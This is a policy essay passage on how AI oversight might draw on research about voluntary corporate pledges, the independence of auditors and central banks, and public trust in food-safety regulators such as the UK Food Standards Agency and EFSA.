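### Do voluntary measures weaken demand for law?

Self-governance might benefit companies politically even if the public never trusts it, because people may stop asking for laws if voluntary measures make a problem look smaller.

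In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much government regulation they wanted. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The response of activists and officials is striking, since one would expect them to recognise a token gesture.

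In Switzerland, Dennis Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer reached a similar conclusion about companies' conduct abroad. Their 2021 paper from the national research programme NRP 73 is titled *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*.

The three researchers also proposed an explanation, which Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, writes as a formula:

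R = R(P(L), M(L))

Voluntary measures by AI companies can weaken public demand for regulation without making anyone like the companies more. People want more regulation when they expect it to be effective, and less when they think doing more would be costly for companies. The more they think companies are already doing, the less effective they expect further regulation to be, because there seems to be less left for a law to fix. They also expect further measures to cost companies more, because the companies seem to have taken the easy steps already.

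If that is right, exposing a voluntary measure as hollow should lower L and restore the demand. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 on 2,112 Swiss adults, using either supermarkets' plastic packaging or car importers' greenhouse gas emissions as the example. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 per cent of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third read the second group's text followed by an accusation of greenwashing (exaggerating one's environmental efforts).

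The accusation made people think the voluntary measures were less effective, and made them less inclined to believe that protecting the environment suited the companies' interests. But their support for new laws changed only modestly, with the clearest increase on the political right. Kolcava concludes that short-term swings in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies in check, and recommends official targets with enforceable rules in case the voluntary approach fails.

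Modest changes can still matter when a country is evenly divided. In November 2020 the Swiss voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal to hold companies liable for harm abroad. *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), by economiesuisse, a business federation that welcomed the proposal's defeat, reports that 50.7 per cent of voters supported it but that it won in only 8 of the 26 cantons. It needed a majority of both voters and cantons, so it failed and a milder law took its place.

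These results cannot be assumed to hold for AI. Companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, yet 86 per cent of Americans want independent standards. Few people may have heard of the frameworks, or demand for independent standards might be even higher without them. But the experiments do suggest that a modest pledge signed by every major developer would weaken that demand more than any other voluntary measure. This fits Gallup's finding that Americans are much happier with rules that companies write together than with rules that each company writes for itself.

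Weaker demand for law isn't always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a 2019 article, notes that self-regulation can be cheaper than public regulation, so society may gain when it replaces a law. That gain depends on companies doing what they promise. For frontier AI, someone outside the company would have to check this, and the company often chooses the checker.

### Who chooses the auditor?

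The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013). The law there required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

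The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
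- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the legal limit for soot and other particles, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

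People in the same profession, doing the same job in the same state, became much more honest when someone else chose and paid them. This is a strong reason not to rely on AI evaluators' good character, even if they have it. But the researchers changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a public body that randomly assigned evaluators to companies, paid them from a levy on the whole industry, and had a second team repeat some of the tests. Whether the state should also license evaluators is a separate question. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could check an auditor's work by measuring the chimney again. If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model, the mistake may go unnoticed. Random assignment would also achieve less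 because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, so evaluators would keep meeting the same clients.

Access may be a bigger problem than money. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and a company can favour evaluators it finds agreeable, limit what they see, or restrict what its employees may tell them. If Korbak's account is accurate, an OpenAI researcher lost his job over how he spoke to an evaluator the company had invited in. Changing who pays evaluators would leave part of the conflict of interest in place if companies still controlled access.

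Most Americans want independent third parties to review powerful models, but the polls don't cover who should select the reviewers. People might well feel differently if they learned that the company had chosen them. Gujarat's auditors were also backed by a regulator that could penalise or close plants, so an honest report had consequences for the plant. By contrast, a company can still release a dangerous model after METR publishes an honest report about it.

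## Independence from politicians: the record of central banks

A public agency with legal powers could stop a model that METR can only criticise. But the politicians who create such an agency can interfere with it, and they may want a model released for reasons unrelated to safety. Central banks are the best-studied attempt to deal with this problem. Many elected governments have given them control of interest rates, which affect nearly every household and business, and promised not to interfere. Countries that did this have tended to see lower inflation, but public trust in their central banks still rises and falls with the economy and with people's opinion of politics in general.

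### On paper, in practice and in the public's eyes

Legal independence is the protection a statute gives an agency through long terms for its leaders, limits on dismissing them, a separate budget, and the right to decide without a minister's approval. Practical independence is how far politicians actually leave the agency alone, and perceived independence is how far people believe they do.

A law granting a central bank independence doesn't guarantee that politicians will respect it. In *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) cite Turkey, where President Erdoğan fired three central bank governors in less than two years because they wouldn't follow his unorthodox views on interest rates. Researchers therefore often measure practical independence by how frequently governors lose their jobs. That measure misses quieter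 pressure, which is common. *Trust in central banks*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Ehrmann, cites data on 118 central banks in the 2010s. In an average year, about 10 per cent of them came under political pressure, including some with strong legal protection, and politicians nearly always wanted looser monetary policy.

In *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) measured perceived independence by asking Americans how far they agreed with five statements about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank: that the law protects it from interference, that it sets interest rates without needing officials' approval, that its leaders are chosen for their expertise, that it controls its own budget, and that it won't tolerate higher inflation to shrink the government's debts.

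### Why governments give power away

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a promise can be the best policy when a government makes it but not when the time comes to keep it, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government's best policy is to announce that it won't build flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody builds houses there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

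Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. If workers expect stable prices, they agree to modest wage rises. The government can then cut interest rates and let prices rise faster than anyone expected, which makes labour cheaper and creates jobs for a while. A simple version of their model gives the government's loss as:

loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, *a* is how much the government dislikes inflation, and *b* is how much it values the extra jobs that unexpected inflation creates. People form their expectations before the government chooses the inflation rate. Raising inflation slightly then does harm at a rate of *a*π and brings a benefit at a rate of *b*, so the government raises it until the two are equal, at π = b/a.

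Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, so that the government picks inflation of 4 per cent. Its loss then depends on what people expected (a negative loss is a gain):

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government's loss is 8 lower if it delivers 4 per cent inflation than if it delivers none. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent and ask for wages to match. The country ends up with a loss of 8 and no extra jobs. If the government had promised zero inflation, been believed by everyone and kept its promise, the loss would have been 0.

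Concern for its reputation can keep a government from cheating. If people who had been fooled once never believed the government again, it would gain 8 from cheating in the first year and lose 8 in every later year. A government expecting to stay in office for a long time would keep its word, but one facing an election in six months might not.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. With the same numbers, a central banker whose *a* is 4 instead of 1 would choose inflation of 1 per cent. Judged by the public's values, the loss would be 0.5 instead of 8. But such a person may also do too little to fight a recession. The arrangement works only if the government can't overrule or dismiss the central banker when it starts to prefer inflation of 4 per cent.

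*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the American central bank, cites a long line of research finding that countries whose central banks have more legal independence have lower and steadier inflation. It is less clear how much of this difference is due to independence. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) cites evidence that countries with long experience of inflation come to dislike it more, which may lead their governments to grant central banks more independence. The public's dislike of inflation could then explain both the legal independence and the low inflation.

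### A promise to block unsafe models

A government that promises to block any AI model that fails its safety tests has a similar problem. Suppose, for illustration, that good safeguards would cost a developer $1 billion and a blocked model would cost it $10 billion in lost sales. The safeguards are then worth buying if the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the government would block an unsafe model.

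Suppose a model fails its safety tests a few months before an election. The developer has already paid to train it, hospitals and businesses are waiting for it, and a foreign rival is about to launch a similar one. Even an honest, competent minister could conclude that it would be best to make an exception and approve it. Developers who expect ministers to reason like this will skip the safeguards, and ministers will face more and more unsafe models.

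Shoppers notice within a year or two if a government breaks its promise on inflation, but a lenient decision on an AI model may have no visible effect for years, or ever. Voters can't punish a breach they can't see, so a politician's concern for their reputation is a weaker safeguard for AI than for inflation. This strengthens the case for giving the decision to an independent agency, though voters would find the agency just as hard to judge.

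Politicians mostly want central banks to loosen monetary policy, but they could press an AI agency to be either more lenient or stricter. After a serious accident, ministers might demand bans on harmless models. Rogoff's remedy of appointing somebody stricter than the public would help only against pressure to be lenient.

### When unelected officials may decide

All this gives a government a reason to hand over power, but it doesn't show that unelected officials have a right to hold it. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended that right from the 1990s on. Like Scharpf, he pointed out that democracies already keep some decisions away from elected majorities. He argued that a regulator doesn't need an electoral mandate if its job is to make people in general better off, for example by correcting a market failure, but that elected politicians should decide whether to take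 from one group to give to another. He also thought the regulator must have a narrow legal mandate, give reasons for what it does and answer to the courts.

Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution is hard to draw for frontier AI. Delaying a model that speeds up medical research might protect everybody from a biological attack but harm patients who are ill now. His argument applies much better to an agency that checks models against a limit somebody else has set than to one that chooses the limit.

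In his 2018 book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set stricter conditions for insulating an agency from day-to-day politics. He worried that independent central banks were collecting too much power. The table paraphrases his main conditions and applies them to central banks and to AI safety.

| Condition | Central bank | AI safety agency |
|---|---|---|
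| Legislators can state a clear goal and monitor it | Yes, an inflation target | Not yet |
| Public preferences are fairly stable | Mostly, since few people like inflation | Uncertain; an accident or a medical breakthrough could change them |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promise | Yes | Yes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | Partly; testing is immature, and many of the experts work for the developers |
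| The agency need not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Only partly; high interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers | Only if elected politicians set the acceptable risk |
| Legislators can supervise the agency properly | Yes, through regular hearings | Difficult, because some test results must stay secret |

AI safety clearly meets the condition about promises. Central banks don't fully meet all the conditions either, so an AI agency could fall short on one or two and still succeed. But the lack of a clear goal makes several other problems worse. Legislators can't supervise an agency properly without knowing what it is supposed to achieve, and an agency with a vague goal ends up making the choices about values itself.

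### No inflation rate for AI safety

Statistics offices publish an inflation rate every month, so when euro area inflation exceeded 10 per cent in autumn 2022, anyone could see that the ECB had missed its 2 per cent target, and its officials had to explain why. There is no comparable statistic for AI safety, so the public can't judge an AI overseer's performance in the same way.

A legislature could require, for instance, that the chance of an AI catastrophe stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. But it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident, from results alone, that the agency was meeting this limit. Counting smaller accidents would be quicker, but a low count might mean that companies were hiding them, and small accidents may be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

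The more practical option is to write the goal in terms of what a model can do. Elected politicians could decide, say, that no company may release a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to produce a dangerous virus. The agency would design the tests and decide whether each model passes. In central banking, DiGiuseppe and colleagues call the equivalent arrangement "instrument independence", as opposed to "goal independence", which lets the central bank choose its own targets. The Bank of England has had instrument independence since 1997. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank sets interest rates to meet it.

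This leaves the value judgement to elected politicians and keeps them out of the technical one. It has two weaknesses. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test, so meeting the target is weaker evidence of success than stable prices are for a central bank. And because AI changes quickly, politicians would often have to revise the list of forbidden abilities, which would give them regular chances to weaken it when it gets in the way of a popular model. Delaying any relaxation until after the next election would reduce the temptation.

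### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Legal independence is now being tested in the United States. President Trump, who has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, announced in August 2025 that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. No president had fired a Fed governor before, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*.

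Federal Reserve governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026. By five votes to four, the court held that this protection is constitutional, that judges can review a dismissal, and that governors must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed. Governor Lisa Cook could therefore stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The court said "cause" requires a serious reason, which depends partly on how closely the alleged misconduct relates to a governor's duties. It did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was serious enough. PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that on the same day the court let presidents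 dismiss the heads of other agencies at will. A new American AI agency therefore probably couldn't copy the Fed's protection.

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure, and in October he set up a committee of inquiry, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his top economic adviser and two other people he chose for senior posts. On 6 November the two sides jointly asked a judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Later that month Cook refused to appear before the committee, and her lawyer called it a "façade" for a decision that the White House had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for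 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

The law has succeeded in keeping Cook in her job for more than 15 months after the president tried to remove her, but it hasn't stopped the political pressure on Fed officials. The Justice Department also tried to investigate Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation, and dropped the case after a judge threw out its subpoenas. Other officials can see that they might face similar treatment if they disagree with the president. The head of an AI agency who was about to block a model from a politically favoured company would have the same risk in mind, even with a secure contract.

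### Public opinion as protection

Central banks' independence also relies on politicians' fear of voters. Ehrmann cites research showing that politicians in euro countries are more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it is low, especially if their own economy is growing slowly. In 1974 Helmut Schmidt, soon to become West German chancellor, advised his party's leaders in a confidential report not to pick a public fight with the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side".

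Some historians think the Bundesbank earned this trust by standing up to governments and making unpopular decisions. If they are right, an AI agency could gain trust by blocking a model that ministers wanted. That would be risky for a new agency, though, because it would have no record comparable to the Bundesbank's decades of low inflation.

Trust in the ECB started high compared with trust in most national institutions, then fell once the global financial crisis began. Ehrmann, Stracca and Soudan (2012), in *Explaining EU citizens’ trust in the ECB in normal and crisis times*, studied answers to Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. They attribute the fall up to spring 2010 to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and the troubles of the banks, which people associated with the ECB. People who knew more about the ECB trusted it more, and this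 difference grew during the crisis. The survey asked only whether people trusted the ECB, not what they trusted it to do, so some respondents may have been expressing a view of bankers or of the EU.

*Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank* covers twelve euro countries from 1999 to 2012 and links the fall in trust in the ECB during the crisis mainly to rising unemployment. The ECB's primary task is to keep prices stable, and it has much less control over jobs, particularly in a single country.

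Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov (2016), in *Who Supports the ECB*, found no significant link between actual inflation and trust in the ECB from 1999 to 2015, even though the ECB is supposed to control inflation. Personal characteristics generally mattered more than economic conditions. However, inflation in the euro area stayed low for most of that time, so people had little to react to.

The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 was the worst in the euro's history, yet in the ECB's monthly consumer survey, average trust in the bank fell only gradually from mid-2021, and by no more than it had risen earlier in the pandemic. ECB (2024) puts it at just above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, close to its level in April 2020. Europeans didn't trust the bank much before the surge, and the surge reduced their trust only slightly. In Ehrmann's gloomier account of central banks in general, the surge and the banks'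 poor forecasts did substantial and lasting damage.

The fall was steeper in the United States. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in the Fed's chair fell from 58 per cent in April 2020 to 36 per cent in April 2023. But the presidency also changed hands during that period, which affects confidence in the Fed as well.

### The Fed and the president's party

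Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, analysed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2023. In every year, people who supported the president's party had the most confidence in the Fed's chair. After adjusting for age, sex, education and income, they estimated that the gap in confidence between supporters of the president's party and those of the opposing party was about 16 percentage points up to 2008, 20 from 2009 to 2019, and 31 from 2020. Many Americans seem to have judged the Fed as if the president set interest rates, although no president did so in those years.

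This pattern did not hold when Binder and colleagues ran their own survey around Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did. The inflation of the previous years may have done lasting damage to Republicans' trust, or they may have become more sceptical of experts in general. Giving people information about the Fed's structure and appointments did little to close the gap.

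Kuang and colleagues had more success with information, in an experiment with 5,532 Americans on inauguration day. They randomly gave some participants one of three short messages, about how the Fed's leaders are appointed, its non-partisan goals, or how it had helped bring inflation down from 9 to about 3 per cent. A week later, all three messages had made people more likely to see the Fed as politically neutral, but only the message about goals had increased perceived independence. None had clearly increased trust in the Fed's ability to manage inflation and unemployment, not even the one about its success in lowering inflation. This is discouraging for an agency that hopes to win trust by publicising its results, though one short message is a weak test of that strategy.

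In the experiment closest to the Cook dispute, DiGiuseppe and colleagues described the Fed to about 1,500 Americans in August 2024 and asked whether it should have more or less independence. Nearly half wanted no change, about 30 per cent wanted less independence and under 20 per cent wanted more. The researchers then told some respondents that the president would probably gain power over interest rates if the Fed lost independence.

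Reading this fact raised support for independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest but clear effect. Many people had apparently not considered who would take over. The effect was 44 per cent of a standard deviation among people who also read that the other party was likely to win the presidency, and 15 per cent among those who read that their own party was likely to win. After the election, support rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

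A poll on an independent AI agency would probably have the same weakness if it named no alternative. Naming the president or prime minister as the alternative would probably raise support for the agency, especially among people who voted for somebody else.

### What explains the ups and downs

Independence may help explain why trust in the ECB started higher than trust in most national institutions, and it clearly appeals to people who fear what a politician would do with a central bank's power. But it can't explain why trust in the ECB fell during the financial crisis, since the treaty that protects the bank didn't change, or why American opinion of the Fed swings from one president to the next.

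Performance explains more, but people seem to judge central banks by the economic conditions they experience rather than by the official target. In Europe, trust followed unemployment more closely than inflation. General trust in politics accounts for much of the rest, through confidence in EU institutions in Europe and party loyalty in the United States. Most of this evidence is correlational, so the exact share each factor explains is uncertain, but economic conditions and general political trust fit the changes in trust in central banks much better than independence does.

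Central banks also depend less on public acceptance than an AI agency would. A higher interest rate takes effect whether or not borrowers think the bank had a right to set it, which the surveys on trust didn't measure. A ban on an AI model is easier to evade. And if Europeans blamed the ECB for job losses it could do little about, people may blame an AI agency when AI replaces workers, even if the agency's only job is to keep dangerous models off the market and it does that well.

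## Expertise and openness: the record of food-safety regulators

Food-safety regulation is closer to AI oversight than central banking is. Food-safety regulators judge companies' products, often using evidence the companies supply, and when they do well the public sees nothing happen. Britain is an especially useful case because people there stopped believing official statements about food in the 1990s but now mostly trust the regulator. Openness probably helped restore that trust, but experiments suggest that it raises trust less reliably than reformers hoped.

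### A ministry with two jobs

In the 1980s the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food promoted British farming and oversaw the safety of much of what farms produced. Government vets identified BSE in cattle in November 1986. A frank warning about beef would have hurt the farmers the ministry had a duty to help.

In February 1989 a scientific working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and seldom mentioned the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and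 that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the public inquiry into BSE, which reported in October 2000. He concluded that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely thought the risk was remote and feared causing a panic, so they set out to reassure people, who felt betrayed when the reassurance turned out to be wrong. Phillips also found that the ministry had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone dispute this in *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), arguing that the ministry's two jobs, supporting farmers and protecting consumers, affected which questions it put to its scientists and what it told the public.

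The public could not judge who was right, because the ministry had made its decisions in secret. Even if its officials were fair, anyone who knew about its two jobs had good reason to doubt them. The nutritionist Philip James had reached much the same conclusion in a 1997 report for the Labour Party. In his summary, which appears in the University of Reading's *Proposed UK Food Standards Agency*, he blamed secrecy and the perception that political and industrial interests were deciding questions of food safety. He also warned that educating consumers doesn't reduce their distrust unless the system changes.

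James wanted an agency whose governing body included people from industry but gave consumer and public interests a majority. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000, with a legal duty to protect public health and consumers' other interests in food. No minister heads it, and it reports to Parliament through health ministers instead of agriculture ministers. In its plans, as quoted by the University of Reading, the government also promised that the agency would be "free to make its advice and findings public".

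The UK Food Standards Agency was more open than most regulators. Its first chairman, Krebs (2005), reports that for its first five years the board held all its food policy meetings in public. Between 50 and 100 people usually came, and another 1,800 watched his last meeting online. The agency also openly discussed the possibility that BSE had infected sheep, which nobody could confirm or rule out at the time. Krebs was assessing his own record, but he also cited an outside review in which most of the 125 organisations and individuals who commented thought the agency had kept its promises.

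### How much the public trusts the agency

The share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002, according to Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines*. By November 2019 it was 12 per cent. But the disease was disappearing from British herds, so concern would probably have fallen under any competent regulator.

Trust in the agency is harder to trace, because its surveys have changed both the question and the people who answer it.

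| Survey date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Everyone | 63% confident in the agency's role |
| March 2010 | People who had heard of it | 50% rated it as an organisation they could trust |
| November 2019 | People who had heard of it | 73% trusted it to do its job |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | People who knew at least a little about it | 78% trusted it to do its job |
| April to July 2023 | The same | 69% |
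| April to July 2024 | The same | 69% |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | The same | 78% |
| May to August 2025 | The same | 79% |

The two figures for 2010 come from the same survey, reported in Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010). The confidence question offered answers such as "fairly confident", while the trust question used a scale from 1 to 7 with words only at each end. In *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, a review for the agency, Bryson and Purdon (2010) thought such differences explained much of the gap. Trust seems to have risen a great deal by 2019, when the Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020) found it at 73 per cent, but by then the agency was asking a different question. No survey asked one consistent question from the BSE years onwards, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

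The later figures are from Food and You 2, the agency's main survey, and are comparable with one another. In the latest round, 79 per cent of those asked trusted the agency and 1 per cent distrusted it (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026, *Food and You 2 Annual Report*). The survey puts this question only to people who say they know something about the agency. They were 58 per cent of adults in that round, so about 46 per cent of everyone surveyed said they trusted it.

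Shillitoe and colleagues asked people who did not know the agency a similar question, replacing its name with "the government agency responsible for food safety". When their answers were included, 83 per cent were confident that the agency would protect the public from food-related risks, which suggests that people who did not know the agency weren't necessarily hostile to it. An AI regulator might also win broad confidence from people who could not name it.

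Trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA) fell by nine points in early 2023, and the agency asked the polling company Ipsos to help find out why. The agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* notes that trust in government was falling at the same time. Most of the people who stopped trusting the agency moved to "neither trust nor distrust", and trust recovered after the 2024 general election. The timing suggests that even a well-regarded independent agency loses trust when people lose faith in politics, as central banks do. But food prices were also rising fast in 2023, and confidence in the whole food supply chain fell by eight points, so politics may not be the only reason.

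The same study cites research on six countries by Unni Kjærnes and colleagues, which found that where trust in food was high, strong trust in the state made up for distrust of the food industry. A good AI regulator might similarly make up for public distrust of AI companies. However, the Food Standards Agency points out that consumers have little choice but to trust the food system, because everyone has to eat and hardly anyone can test their own food. Most people can still refuse to use a particular AI model, though they can't so easily avoid other people's use of it.

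### Glyphosate in Europe

The European Union responded to BSE by separating risk assessment from risk management. Since 2002, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed risks by estimating how dangerous something is and to whom. The European Commission and national governments manage those risks by deciding what to allow, and they can weigh costs, ethics and public opinion as well as the science. For AI, the equivalent would be to have specialists test models and elected politicians choose the acceptable level of risk.

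The arrangement ran into trouble over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency relied on published studies, including research on the commercial mixtures that farmers spray. EFSA assessed only glyphosate itself, and its evidence included unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. Citizens couldn't easily find out which body was right, because EFSA kept many of the studies confidential.

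More than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition to the Commission, calling for a ban and for regulators to rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. National governments, which are supposed to make the licensing decision, struggled to agree. They renewed the licence for five years in November 2017, after Germany's agriculture minister voted in favour without the environment minister's agreement. In 2023 they failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the decision passed to the Commission, which renewed the licence for ten years.

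EFSA could not have ended this dispute by doing better science. Some opponents cared mainly about wildlife, or disliked industrial farming and Monsanto, the company that first sold glyphosate. Risk management was supposed to deal with such concerns, but many politicians preferred to argue about cancer or let somebody else decide. A government that separates AI testing from decisions on release would have the same problem if ministers refused to take responsibility for an unpopular choice.

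National Law Review's *Data disclosure* (2019) lists two cases in which Green members of the European Parliament and, separately, Anthony Tweedale went to court for access to the glyphosate studies. Both won on 7 March 2019. According to Greens/EFA, the Greens' parliamentary group, the judges decided that the public interest in the cancer risk outweighed the companies' trade secrets.

Three months later the EU passed a law that made several changes from 27 March 2021:

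- EFSA publishes companies' studies at the start of an assessment, in a form that anyone can search and download, according to ANSES's *The European Transparency Regulation*, a guide by the French food-safety agency.
- Companies can ask for confidentiality, but EFSA decides whether to grant it.
- EFSA asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists, as Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force* (2021) explains. Commission staff also inspect laboratories that produce the studies.
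- Companies have to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, and EFSA keeps a database of them, according to a summary by the European Parliament. This makes it harder to drop a study that gives an unwelcome result.

The petitioners got the studies published, but companies still choose and pay the laboratories in most cases. The law lets outsiders check for bias without removing the financial reason for it. The manufacturers had submitted their evidence on glyphosate before the new rules applied, so the 2023 deadlock doesn't show that greater openness failed.

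### Competence and shared values

The American psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued in *Social Trust* (1995) that people trust those who seem to share their values on the matter at hand. Most people can't judge a toxicologist's work, but they can form an impression of what she cares about. If they are right, EFSA could not have answered its critics just by hiring better toxicologists.

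Michael Siegrist, a Swiss psychologist, tested this idea with Cvetkovich and Claudia Roth for pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000). People who thought that those in charge shared their values trusted them more, and people with more trust saw greater benefits and smaller risks. Also in 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich found in *Perception of Hazards* that trust was strongly related to perceived risk for hazards people knew little about, but not for familiar ones. AI testing is unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so trust may matter a great deal.

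These studies measured correlations, so causation could run the other way. Being relaxed about pesticides may lead someone to think well of the people who approve them. Shared values may still help explain why Americans of different parties disagree so much about their health agencies.

Competence and values are also hard to separate in practice. For *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (2003), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 1,547 British people about the government's handling of five risks, including genetically modified food and radioactive waste. People who thought the government was competent also tended to think it caring, fair and open, so these judgements formed a single general impression. Scepticism, such as a suspicion that industry had too much influence, was a separate dimension. A person could be fairly trusting and fairly sceptical at once,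 which Poortinga and Pidgeon call critical trust and think may be healthier than complete faith. If people rely on an AI agency's rulings but still want somebody to check them, the agency hasn't necessarily failed.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its management. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The good news that raised trust most was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant. This suggests that people want outsiders to have real power, though the students were rating imaginary events.

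Poortinga and Pidgeon repeated the exercise on GM food with 396 British people in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). Bad news again affected trust more than good news on average, but people with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to fit what they already believed. Bad news had the greater effect mainly among people in the middle. This suggests that Slovic's principle is partly right, but that part of his result reflected existing hostility to nuclear power.

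The FSA's figures fit this more moderate view. Trust fell by nine points between two surveys in 2023 and recovered just as quickly, rising by nine between two surveys in 2024–25. But few people had moved to outright distrust. After BSE, by contrast, the government had been badly wrong about a fatal disease, and it needed a new institution and probably years of work to regain confidence.

### How many people want experts to decide?

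In 2017 Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether it would be good for experts, rather than elected officials, to make decisions according to what they thought best for the country. A median of 49 per cent said it would be good and 46 per cent said it would be bad. Support for government by experts was surprisingly high, but respondents did not have to choose between it and representative democracy, which far more of them approved of.

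Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani used a stricter measure in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022), a study of nine European democracies. They looked for people who preferred expertise, disliked party politics and believed ordinary citizens shouldn't be in charge. They found a distinct group with these attitudes, but it was a minority. Populists share this group's dislike of politicians but want ordinary citizens, rather than experts, to replace them.

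Most people therefore seem to want experts to work within a democratic system. Poll support for "independent experts" on AI is good evidence that the public wants knowledgeable testers, but poor evidence that it wants those experts to choose the acceptable level of risk. The third of Americans in Navigator's poll who picked a new agency like the Food and Drug Administration may have wanted both expertise and political accountability.

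### Publishing reasons and admitting doubt

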